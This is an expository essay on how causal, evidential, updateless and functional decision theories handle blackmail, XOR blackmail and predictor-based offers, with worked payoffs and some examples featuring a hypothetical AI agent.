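A target can use the devices that Schelling described for threateners, but it usually needs stronger ones. A threatener's forfeit only has to exceed k, while a target's has to exceed D − c. In mechanical blackmail, the target has to make paying $1,000 worse than losing $1,000,000, so it needs a contract under which it forfeits more than $999,000 if it pays. In counterfactual blackmail, the forfeit has to exceed $50 million.

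Like the house buyer's bet, such a contract is weak because the other party can release the target from it. After the letter arrives, the target would pay up to $999,000 for a release, and the other party receives nothing if the target keeps its word. Both would therefore gain from a release at, say, $10,000. A threatener who foresees this will run the program anyway, and the target will pay $11,000 instead of $1,000. The contract protects the target only if the target can't reach the other party within 24 hours, or if that party would lose more by granting releases than it could charge for them.

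The target can commit without a forfeit by giving control of its money to a trustee who has orders never to pay blackmailers and who loses nothing if the information comes out. The threatener must then predict the trustee's choice instead of the target's. For this to work, the target must be unable to dismiss the trustee in time and must make sure that threateners know about the arrangement. A perfect predictor knows by assumption, but an ordinary threatener who hasn't heard of the trustee will start the program, and the target will lose $1,000,000.

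### Reputation

A target can build a reputation for refusing without a contract, but it may have to turn down real demands to do so. Each refusal costs it D − c more than paying would. In mechanical blackmail, that difference is $999,000, so refusing once is worthwhile only if it deters at least 999 later demands. In counterfactual blackmail, the difference is $50 million, so deterring one later demand for $100 million more than makes up for it. Reputation is therefore most useful against threateners who demand a large share of the damage they threaten.

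Backward induction can prevent a reputation from forming even when the sums are favourable. Selten showed this in 1978 with the chain store paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, he gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If he enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

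In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The 20th competitor knows this and enters regardless of what happened before. A price war in the 19th town would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. The chain earns 2 in each of the 20 towns, a total of 40. If it instead threatens to fight in the first 17 towns and the competitors there believe it, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of the 17 enter and the chain has to fight them, it earns 41. Selten accepted this induction as correct game theory, but he thought that real people don't decide by such reasoning alone and that a policy of deterrence could be sensible.

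The same argument applies to a causal agent that expects 20 researchers with viruses, one after another. It will pay the last one whatever happens earlier, so refusing the 19th can't deter the 20th. It therefore pays the 19th too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. The agent pays $2 billion in total. If it could deter the other 19 by refusing the first, it would lose only $150 million.

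Two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, showed in 1982 that the paradox can be avoided if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will fight every entrant. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because sharing the market even once would prove that it was ordinary.

With Selten's payoffs, the last competitor stays out if he thinks a price war is more than 50 percent likely. Only a chain that enjoys fighting would fight him, but an ordinary chain might fight the second-to-last competitor to deter the last one. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, a 25 percent suspicion that the chain enjoys fighting is therefore enough to keep the second-to-last competitor out, and the threshold halves again with each earlier town. If competitors begin with a 1 percent suspicion,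 none of the first 14 will enter.

A target of blackmail can benefit from the same kind of doubt if threateners suspect that it may be unable or unwilling to pay. But a good predictor has no such doubt. If she has read a program's source code and knows that it would pay her, she learns nothing from seeing it refuse somebody else. A causal agent therefore gains nothing by refusing one perfect predictor to deter the next. It has to change the facts the predictor relies on, by actually committing to refuse rather than bluffing.

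The most direct way for an agent to commit not to pay is to change its own preferences. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI system at least as capable as a human in every field, that gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail. The change makes sense by the system's old preferences if it leads others to treat the system better, which requires that they can at least partly observe its new preferences. In mechanical blackmail, the new dislike of paying would have to outweigh $999,000.

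Miller and colleagues add that this ability weakens ordinary reputation. An agent that can regain trust by visibly rewriting itself has less to lose by breaking its word, so others will rely less on its record.

### When the threatener holds the original code

Being able to rewrite itself does not fully protect a CDT agent from blackmail. The agent could notice that it is an attractive victim and turn itself into an agent that refuses, but Soares and Fallenstein showed that it will not always want to make this change.

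Their simplest example involves no threat. A CDT agent is about to meet an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate if it can, since the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it will decline. It reasons that the change can no longer affect the copy, and that defecting is better whatever the copy does. The copy reasons in the same way, so each gets 1. The agent wants the same things at both times, but after the copying it regards the copy's choice as beyond its influence.

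Retro blackmail puts a threatener in the place of the copy. The sums are the same as in counterfactual blackmail, and events take place in this order:

1. The agent starts to run on its original code.
2. The researcher gets a copy of that code.
3. The agent, which knows what the researcher is planning, has an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it will refuse.
4. The researcher uses the original code to predict what the agent will do, including whether it will take that opportunity. He deploys the virus if he is confident that the agent will pay.
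5. If he has deployed it, the agent pays $100 million or loses $150 million.

At the third step, a CDT agent treats the researcher's prediction as independent of its own choice, because he bases the prediction on the original code, which the agent can no longer change. This gives the following table.

| | Researcher predicts that the agent will accept the rewrite | Researcher predicts that the agent will decline it |
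|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 0 | −$150 million |
| Agent declines | 0 | −$100 million |

If the researcher predicts that the agent will accept the rewrite, he never deploys the virus, and the rewrite makes no difference. If he predicts that the agent will decline, he deploys the virus, and an agent that has made itself unable to pay loses an extra $50 million. Let s be the probability the agent assigns to the researcher predicting that it will decline. The agent expects accepting the rewrite to cost it s × $50 million and gain it nothing, so it declines. The researcher can follow the same reasoning, so he deploys the virus and collects $100 million.

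The agent would even pay to avoid the protective rewrite. If s is 1, which is a consistent belief for an agent that knows how it reasons, it would pay any amount under $50 million to stop somebody from installing the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein put the figure at $49 million. An agent that paid this much and then met the researcher's demand would lose $149 million, whereas accepting the rewrite would cost it nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen the rewrite too.

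A CDT agent would decline the rewrite even if it could make it before the researcher obtained the code, provided it knew that he would use the original version, because nothing the agent does after it starts running can affect that version. A commitment therefore helps a causal agent only against predictions based on information that dates from after the commitment. If the researcher makes a prediction next year from last year's code, an agent deciding today whether to commit will treat that prediction as already fixed. An ordinary threatener with old information would misjudge an agent that had since changed, but the researcher would not, because he can work out from the old code whether the agent will change.

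Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes the successor that a CDT agent would write if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor has examined the successor itself. It takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out from that what the successor would be like. If the successor goes on to write further agents, they all inherit the same dividing line, namely the moment at which the first CDT agent wrote its code. A comment on *Can you control the past* draws the conclusion that a CDT agent has no real way to repair itself. (The description assumes that others care only about what the successor will choose. If someone paid large sums to agents for choosing options in alphabetical order, a CDT agent would write a successor that did that.)

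A defender of CDT can reply that the agent is right to decline the rewrite. The old code is already in the researcher's hands, or will be whatever the agent does, and an agent that rewrote itself and met the virus anyway would have needlessly lost $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein would answer that this can't happen, because a perfect predictor never expects an agent to decline a rewrite that it goes on to accept. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and retro blackmail doesn't settle it. But it does show that defenders of CDT can't avoid the disagreement by saying that a causal agent will commit itself whenever that is useful. They have to say that paying the researcher is rational.

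How much this matters in practice depends on how good such predictors can be. The researcher can easily keep an old copy of a program, but it is much harder to work out from that copy what the program will have become after years of learning and rewriting. He also has to be confident enough in his prediction to stake $150 million of his own money on it.

### Does EDT have the same problem?

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT suffers from a similar instability, for similar reasons, but don't work through an example. Retro blackmail isn't an example, because an EDT agent accepts the rewrite at the third step, even though the researcher already has its code. The agent hasn't yet learned the researcher's prediction, and it regards its own choice as very good evidence about that prediction, since both come from the same code. If it accepts, he has almost certainly foreseen this and will leave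 it alone. If it declines, it can expect to lose $100 million.

Knowing the prediction stops an EDT agent from committing to refuse. Suppose the researcher tells the agent, before it can rewrite itself, that he has predicted payment and is about to deploy the virus. If he has even a tiny error rate, so that the calculation is well defined, the EDT agent now expects the virus whatever it does. Accepting the rewrite would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it declines, just as a CDT agent would.

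EDT is thus unstable too, but an EDT agent stops wanting to commit once it learns what the threatener has concluded, while a CDT agent stops once it can no longer influence her information, even if it has no idea what she will conclude. EDT agents also change their minds in XOR blackmail, a scheme that works on them but not on CDT agents. They pay after reading the letter, but would have agreed beforehand to bind themselves not to.

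## How can a predictor take money without making a threat?

In XOR blackmail, the predictor neither causes nor threatens harm. It gets money from EDT agents because they treat their own choices as evidence about facts they can't change. CDT agents don't pay, but a seller who can predict their choices can get them to buy boxes that are usually empty, even when they know how she decides which boxes to fill. EDT agents refuse to buy these boxes.

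### A truthful letter

Soares and Fallenstein set out the original version with the two characters of counterfactual blackmail, a rich AI system and a researcher who can predict it perfectly. This time there is no virus. The system has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of a rumour. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4 percent, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. The researcher, who has a reputation for honesty, finds out whether the scandal is real. He drafts a letter asking for $100 million, and sends it only in these two cases:

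- There is no scandal, and the system will pay if it gets the letter.
- There is a scandal, and the system will refuse to pay if it gets the letter.

The letter states this rule but not which case has occurred. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true, here "there is a scandal" and "the system will pay".) The possible outcomes are as follows.

| | System that would pay | System that would refuse |
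|---|---|---|
| No scandal (99.6 percent) | Gets the letter, loses $100 million | Gets no letter, loses nothing |
| Scandal (0.4 percent) | Gets no letter, loses $150 million | Gets the letter, loses $150 million |

Once the letter has arrived, only two of the four cells are still possible. If the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A system that follows EDT pays because it expects to lose less that way.

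CDT treats the scandal as a fact that paying can't change. Let s be the probability the system assigns to a scandal after reading the letter. Its expected loss is $100 million plus s × $150 million if it pays, and s × $150 million if it refuses, so refusing is better by $100 million whatever s is. A CDT agent that knows it will refuse can infer from the letter that the scandal is real, but paying would still only add $100 million to its losses.

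On average, a system that would pay loses

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million,

and one that would refuse loses 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Scandals cost both of them the same $0.6 million. The other $99.6 million goes to the researcher. An EDT agent can do this sum too, so before the researcher makes his forecast it would give up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

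Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites. The damage would be $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000 in the letter. A homeowner who would refuse to pay gets the letter only when her house has termites, so it warns her and she pays nothing for it.

Yudkowsky has objected to calling this blackmail, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything. The baseline tests for threats support his objection, because refusing leaves the homeowner no worse off than if nobody had written to her. But the letter is also an odd offer, because she gets nothing for paying. Under the counterfactual test, the letter counts as extortion, because homeowners do better on average when the predictor expects them to refuse.

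### How good must the forecast be?

Yudkowsky and Soares assume a perfect predictor for simplicity, and say it is trivial to adapt the case to a fallible one. The change can affect whether EDT pays, however. Suppose the researcher's forecast is wrong with probability e, and let s now be the chance of a scandal before any letter arrives. For a system that refuses,

P(scandal | letter and refuse) = s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e].

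With s at 0.4 percent and e at 1 percent, this probability is only 28 percent. Scandals are so rare that most of the letters refusers receive come from wrong forecasts. Refusing loses about $43 million on average, less than the $100 million payment, so an EDT agent refuses. The researcher gets paid only if his error rate is below about 0.2 percent.

The predictor could be much less accurate and still get paid if he asked for less. In the termite case, the payment is a thousandth of the damage. If the rumour has the same 0.4 percent chance of being true, an EDT homeowner pays even when the predictor is wrong 45 percent of the time. A predictor who wants to exploit EDT agents should therefore ask for small payments in connection with large misfortunes.

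### Can the letter be made harmless?

The best-known defence of EDT is Ellery Eells's tickle defence, from the early 1980s. Philosophers usually explain it with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. EDT seems to advise against smoking there, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Eells replied that the lesion affects people's choices through their desires, which they can feel. A woman who notices a strong urge to smoke (the "tickle") already has evidence of the lesion and learns nothing more about it from whether she smokes, so she may as well smoke.

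In XOR blackmail, the researcher's rule links the scandal to the choice itself, not just to a desire that comes before it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent pays even if it knows its own mind perfectly. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, makes the more general point that the defence fails when the act and the good outcome are perfectly correlated.

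The agent could do better against a fallible researcher who forecasts only from inclinations that the agent can feel. If the agent notices an inclination to pay and knows that the researcher relies on it, the agent can work out that he forecast payment, and so that the letter means there is no scandal. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the scandal, and it keeps the $100 million. But a researcher who foresees this reasoning will forecast refusal. If he can foresee whatever the agent concludes, he is the perfect predictor of the original story, and the defence fails again.

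Richard Jeffrey proposed a different repair, called ratification. An agent should choose an act only if it would still prefer that act supposing it had decided to perform it. Suppose a potential smoker has decided to abstain. She probably doesn't have the lesion, so she would prefer to smoke, and her decision to abstain fails the test.

Suppose the recipient has decided to pay. The letter is true of what the recipient actually does, so backing out would still mean there was a scandal. EDT still prefers paying, so the decision to pay passes. A decision to refuse fails, because the recipient would still prefer the good news that comes with paying.

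This result depends on using EDT to compare the acts after the decision. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a ratifiable choice as one that CDT would judge best, given what the agent believes once it knows it will make that choice. An agent that knows it will pay is sure there is no scandal, and an agent that knows it will refuse is sure there is one. Both would rather keep their money, so only refusal is ratifiable. Ratification can stop the payments, but only by bringing in the causal reasoning that EDT was meant to avoid.

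Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, considers the case where the predictor makes the forecast by simulating the agent reading the letter. The simulated agent must be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, or the simulation would be useless for predicting the real agent. So an agent that reads the letter can't be sure whether it is the real one.

Suppose the researcher always runs one simulation and the agent cares only about real money. Across 1,000 cases, four of which involve a scandal, an agent that refuses will read the letter 1,000 times in simulations and four times in reality. Eight of these 1,004 readings occur in cases with a scandal, so an agent that counts each reading as equally likely to be its own expects to lose about $1.2 million by refusing. If it pays instead, there are 1,996 readings, and all but four occur in cases where the real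 agent pays $100 million. The agent expects to lose about $100.1 million by paying, so EDT now tells it to refuse.

Treutlein describes this kind of reasoning as "more updateless", since the agent reasons as though it didn't yet know where in the scenario it was. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same idea to two transparent boxes, where it seems to have the same effect as a commitment.

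The argument is sound for predictors who use such simulations, but some may use other methods. A researcher who proves a theorem about the agent's code, or who has watched similar systems respond to similar letters, doesn't create a simulated reader that could be unsure whether it is in a simulation. The argument also requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money, because if it cared only about its own simulated balance, it would have no reason to protect the real one.

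An EDT agent can also refuse without any simulation if it evaluates policies instead of acts. It chooses the policy that would have been the best news before it read anything. That policy is refusal, which loses $0.6 million on average, while paying loses $100.2 million. But the agent then has to refuse while holding a letter that makes refusal a sure sign of a $150 million loss. Under ordinary EDT, the agent should use everything it knows, including that the letter has come. A defender of the policy version has to explain why the agent should act on a judgement that it would revise given its later evidence.

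### Who is richer, the payer or the refuser?

Some defenders of EDT deny that paying is a mistake. They argue that once the letter has arrived, the cases in which no letter comes are ruled out. Among agents who hold a letter, those who pay lose $100 million and those who refuse lose $150 million, so the payers are better off.

Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers deal with the researcher, and four people in each group have a scandal. He writes to 996 of the payers and four of the refusers. The payers who get letters do better than the refusers who get letters, but those payers would have been free of scandal whatever they did. Each group loses $600 million to scandals, and the payers also give the researcher $99.6 billion.

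The usual argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that, among everyone who meets the predictor, one-boxers end up richer. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that causalists do better if we compare only people whose rooms contain the same amount of money. An evidentialist who rejects this comparison needs a reason for comparing only agents with letters.

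A defender of EDT can distinguish XOR blackmail from Newcomb's problem by what the agent has observed. The agent has read the letter but hasn't seen inside the opaque box, and EDT always takes account of the agent's observations. This is consistent, but it means that EDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem only if they can't see inside the box before choosing. Nor can she defend EDT by saying that its followers always end up richer, because in XOR blackmail they end up poorer by $99.6 million on average.

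### Paying for better news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news" and would approve of an ostrich that hides its head. He meant that EDT favours acts because they would be good signs, even when they do no good. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but think his example, Newcomb's problem, is a poor illustration. FDT also takes one box, even though it doesn't value acts as news.

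They think the problem is that under EDT, an act can gain value merely by making a bad fact seem less likely to the agent, even if the act can't influence that fact. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they offer a case that supports it better because it doesn't need an exotic predictor.

John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes. After tails, the light is red with 90 percent probability and otherwise green. After heads, the probabilities are reversed. If John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it flashes red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of what happened. He is certain he makes the same choice whenever he sees red, and he doesn't know which round he is in.

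John has just seen a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should put the chance of torture at 90 percent. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, seeing a red light that he paid for in the first. That light would be no evidence about the coin, so seeing red is slightly weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In a version where the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, his estimate if he pays is about 87 percent. EDT recommends paying because this estimate is lower.

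But the coin has already landed, and the captors torture payers exactly as often as they torture everyone else. John has paid to get bad news more often, which makes each piece of it weaker evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts migraines to send false alarms as well. Even an EDT agent wouldn't buy the false alarms directly, because they don't change the risk of a migraine. Under EDT, John pays now because doing so is evidence that he also paid in the other round.

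The tickle defence doesn't help John, because his actual choice in the other round is what matters, whatever urges precede it. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would probably change EDT's verdict, but they reject ratification partly because it sometimes rules out every option.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

CDT pays in neither of these cases, because it never counts an act as better for being good news. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer takes its money in another way. A seller offers two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75 percent likely to be right, and the buyer can't make his choice unpredictable by randomizing.

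Whichever box he buys, there is a 75 percent chance that she expected this and left it empty. His average result is

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25,

and the seller makes the same $0.25. He would lose nothing by walking away, and that is what EDT recommends.

CDT uses the probabilities that the buyer assigns to her prediction before he takes his own choice into account. Let p1 be the probability that she predicted he would buy B1, p2 that she predicted B2, and p0 that she predicted neither. These add up to 1. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, and the same goes for B2, so

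P(money in B1) = p0 + p2

P(money in B2) = p0 + p1.

The two probabilities sum to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one of them is one-half or more. The corresponding box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Under CDT, the buyer should take it.

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the seller predicted he would buy B1 (p1) and a 30 percent chance that she predicted B2 (p2). He calculates that B2 is worth $2.10 on average and buys it. But the seller predicts this sort of reasoning well, so B2 is empty 75 percent of the time when he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his own choice as evidence of what she predicted and concludes that the box is worth only $0.75 on average.

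The seller can profit with less than 75 percent accuracy. With a $3 prize, she profits if she is right more than two-thirds of the time, and a less accurate seller can offer a smaller prize. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can offer $2.10. A CDT buyer still expects a profit of at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, while the seller makes 5.5 cents on average. For any accuracy above 50 percent, there is a prize just over $2 at which a CDT buyer will buy and the seller will profit on average.

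A causalist might dismiss an average loss, because the two theories calculate averages differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the scheme so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday.

On Monday, the buyer treats his choice on Tuesday like any other future event. He knows he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 to avoid this looks like a good deal to him, but he could have kept all his money by turning down both offers. This makes the scheme a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss.

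*Dutch-Booking CDT* sketches a more general method for cases in which causal and evidential expectations differ. The agent makes a bet as part of its choice, valuing it by its causal expectation. Right afterwards, before it learns anything else, it is offered a second bet, which it values by its evidential expectation. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller could sell a box for $1 and immediately offer to buy it back unopened for $0.80. The buyer would accept, because he now values the box at $0.75, and would lose $0.20 for certain. But this works only if the second offer is a surprise. A buyer who knew about it would foresee accepting it and wouldn't buy the box. This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer put their extra offer before the sale.

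In *Frustration and Delay*, a CDT agent turns down a free $1,000. The agent can take one of two boxes now, or accept the $1,000 and choose between the same boxes five minutes later. One box holds $1 million and the other nothing, and a brain scan has already forecast which one the agent will end up taking. The agent foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer, with no compensating benefit.

### What can a causalist reply?

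One reply is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough, because it would try to outguess the seller. But the agent would have to be completely unpredictable, since any predictability can cost it money. People do badly at a similar task, playing rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A computer program that follows CDT and has no source of randomness is even easier to predict if the seller has its code.

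The buyer could avoid losing money on average by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would pick a box with money in it half the time, for an average profit of $0.50. But CDT never requires him to use the coin. If he thinks one box is better, CDT requires him to take that one. If he thinks they are equally good, CDT allows him to toss the coin or to take whichever comes first in the alphabet. The seller can also punish randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Because the toss would cause her to do this, CDT recommends choosing deliberately, and he loses money as before.

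Ratification, which requires an option he would still prefer once he knew he would choose it, doesn't help him either. If he knows that he will buy B1, he thinks the money is probably in B2 and prefers to buy that. If he knows that he will buy B2, he prefers B1. If he knows that he will buy neither, he thinks both boxes probably contain money and prefers to buy one. Without an unpredictable coin, every option fails this test, which is the defect Isaacs and Levinstein criticize.

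A causalist could also apply CDT to policies, and follow on Tuesday the plan that it would have been best to commit to on Monday. This avoids the $0.20 payment, but the buyer still loses money in the original version, where there is no earlier decision. It also lets a trivial earlier decision change what the agent does later, which few causalists would accept. Suppose that an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have committed to at his first decision, he takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes after the scan, and he takes both boxes.

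The most promising repair is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single set of probabilities. He might consider one set under which B1 is probably empty and another under which B2 is probably empty, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, and he keeps his dollar. In Newcomb's problem he still takes two boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more under any set of probabilities.

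This repair works because the main argument for taking two boxes doesn't apply to the Adversarial Offer. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gives a better result whatever the predictor has done, but buying B1 is better than walking away only if the seller didn't predict it. A causalist can therefore refuse to buy and still hold that one should take an option that is better in every case. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, which seems fair if "orthodox" means CDT with a single set of probabilities. The case is less damaging to the idea that only the effects of an act should count.

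Some causalists may say that CDT was never meant for buyers whom a seller can predict, just as cars aren't designed to run under water. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Predictable agents also need advice, and a decision theory that has none for them is incomplete.

### Is exploitability a fair test?

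If a theory's followers end up poorer, that doesn't prove the theory wrong, because a predictor could make any theory look bad by paying people to follow a different one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers one-boxers irrational even though they end up richer.

An agent fails Oesterheld and Conitzer's stricter test if it gives up money when it could have walked away without losing any. CDT passes in Newcomb's problem, where its followers leave with $1,000 and would never pay more than that to play, but it fails in the Adversarial Offer. The stricter test also matters more in practice, because anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to sell them boxes, while hardly anyone has a reason to hand out millions of dollars.

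EDT fails the same test in XOR blackmail, at least from the standpoint of someone who hasn't received the letter. The CDT buyer regrets the purchase immediately, but the EDT agent doesn't regret paying, because its payment confirms that there is no scandal and it believes that refusing would have meant losing $150 million.

Before the predictor makes a forecast, however, either agent would bind itself not to pay. The EDT agent would commit to refusing the researcher, and the CDT agent would commit to buying nothing from the seller. We can therefore fault each theory by its own standards, which makes exploitability a better test than a simple comparison of wealth.

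It doesn't settle which of an agent's conflicting judgements is wrong. A causalist can say that committing made sense only while the prediction could still be influenced. An evidentialist can say something similar about the time before and after the letter. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept such explanations for both versions of Newcomb's problem, but argue that the causalist has none for the $0.20 payment. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because CDT treats a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow.

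## How can refusing be rational once the threat has arrived?

Before the threatener makes her forecast, causal and evidential agents would both bind themselves to refuse, but once her letter has arrived, both pay. An agent could avoid this change of mind by choosing its policy as if it had not yet seen the letter and then keeping to it. Or it could treat the forecast as dependent on the choice it is making now. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) use both ideas, so people often treat the ideas as one, though each handles a case that the other doesn't.

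### Choosing a policy first

An agent that uses policy selection chooses the policy that would do best on average, judged before it has observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to counterfactual blackmail, where a researcher demands $100 million from a rich AI system to stop a virus. The best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, so the system refuses even once it has appeared. By the same reasoning, the target of mechanical blackmail should also refuse.

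An agent that selects policies still responds to what it sees. Following the policy "take an umbrella if it is raining", for example, requires looking out of the window. In most problems, the best policy is to do whatever looks best given everything the agent knows at the time. Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection never does worse than deciding afresh after each observation, because an agent that selects policies can always pick the policy of deciding afresh. An agent that decides afresh can't always do what the best policy requires. But this comparison is between averages calculated in advance, and an agent that refuses when the virus is already running still loses $50 million more than one that pays.

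In 1994, the philosopher David Gauthier argued for judging whole policies. Wei Dai made the idea part of updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 post on the web forum LessWrong. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent picks its policy before updating on its observations.

Policy selection specifies what an agent evaluates but not how, so it can be combined with CDT or EDT. A CDT agent that selects policies evaluates each one by what it would cause. Like a commitment, this works in mechanical blackmail only if the threatener's information is recent enough for the policy to influence it.

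Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a CDT agent pays in retro blackmail even if it selects policies, because the researcher forecasts from the agent's original code, which no choice of policy could have influenced.

### When the choice and the forecast come from the same code

The other idea is logical dependence. In retro blackmail, the agent's decision and the researcher's forecast both follow from the same code. If that code leads to refusal, the agent refuses, and a researcher who forecasts perfectly predicts the refusal. No signal has to pass between them, just as two unconnected calculators give the same answer to the same sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky (in 2010) and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (in 2012) independently concluded that an agent should take such links into account.

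Logical dependence is different from correlation. Suppose the two calculators also happen to be pink. If someone had painted one of them green, the other would still be pink. But if the sum had a different answer, both displays would show it.

In retro blackmail, an agent that recognises this dependence accepts the protective rewrite. It reasons that the researcher will have foreseen the rewrite, because the code he is studying will reach the same conclusion as the agent.

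In mechanical blackmail, an agent may recognise that the forecast depends on its decision, but it will still pay, as an EDT agent does, if it treats the letter as a settled fact. It is then reasoning with the forecast fixed, so nothing is left to vary with its decision.

| Agent | Mechanical blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CDT | Pays | Declines the rewrite and pays |
| CDT with policy selection | Refuses | Declines the rewrite and pays |
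| Logical dependence, but takes the letter as settled | Pays | Accepts the rewrite and gets no threat |
| Both ideas (UDT and FDT) | Refuses | Gets no threat |

EDT with policy selection would also do well in both cases, because before the agent has observed anything, its policy is very good evidence about the forecast, whatever the causal relations are. An evidentialist might therefore ask why anyone needs logical dependence.

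Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which correlation misleads an agent that has observed nothing. The agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes its brain and makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a check-up that costs $1,000. If an EDT agent expects to take the $1, it would take the $100 only if a ray had struck, so it treats taking the $100 as a sign that it will lose $900 overall. It therefore takes the $1, which confirms its expectation. An agent that follows logical dependence takes the $100, because the output of its decision function doesn't affect whether a ray strikes.

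### How FDT's formula differs from CDT's

FDT builds both ideas into one formula. It is easiest to read next to CDT's, written out to include what the agent has observed:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(Act = a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(o)

Here x is the agent's observation, for example that a blackmail letter has arrived. P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function given these three inputs.

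The formulas differ in what the agent imagines changing. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act and whatever the act causes. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of its decision function and everything that depends on that output, including the act and any forecast that someone made by working out what the function would do.

CDT and FDT also treat the observation x differently. CDT's formula conditions on x, so the letter has arrived in every scenario the agent considers. In FDT's formula, x is an input to the agent's decision function. The agent asks what would happen if its function responded to a letter by refusing, and one possible answer is that no letter would come. The observation still matters because it determines which input the agent is now choosing a response to.

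The formula refers to itself, since the agent's model must contain a variable for the output of the function that uses the model. This is harmless, because a program can refer to its own output before computing it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy instead of the response to one observation, but they say the difference matters only in some multi-agent problems.

### The calculation with the letter in hand

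An FDT agent that has received the letter in mechanical blackmail compares two scenarios. We first assume that the threatener recognises everyone who would pay and mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e.

- If its function responds to letters by paying, the threatener always sends one, and the agent loses c.
- If its function responds by refusing, she sends one only by mistake, and the agent loses e × D on average.

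Refusing is better when e × D is smaller than c, which is to say when

e < c/D.

With c = $1,000 and D = $1,000,000, the threshold error rate is 0.1 percent, so the agent refuses at 0.09 percent, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, and pays at 0.11 percent.

The ratio c/D is also Ellsberg's critical risk, but he compares it with p, the chance that the threatener will carry out the threat after a refusal. In mechanical blackmail, p is 1. If the threatener might relent, a policy of refusing loses e × p × D, and FDT recommends refusing when e × p is below c/D. Ellsberg's target uses p alone because it has already received the threat, while an FDT agent multiplies p by e because it also counts the cases in which its policy of refusing prevents the threat.

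Real threateners also miss some of the people who would have paid. Let t be the probability that a payer gets a threat. Paying now loses t × c on average, so refusing is better when e × D is smaller than t × c, or

t/e > D/c.
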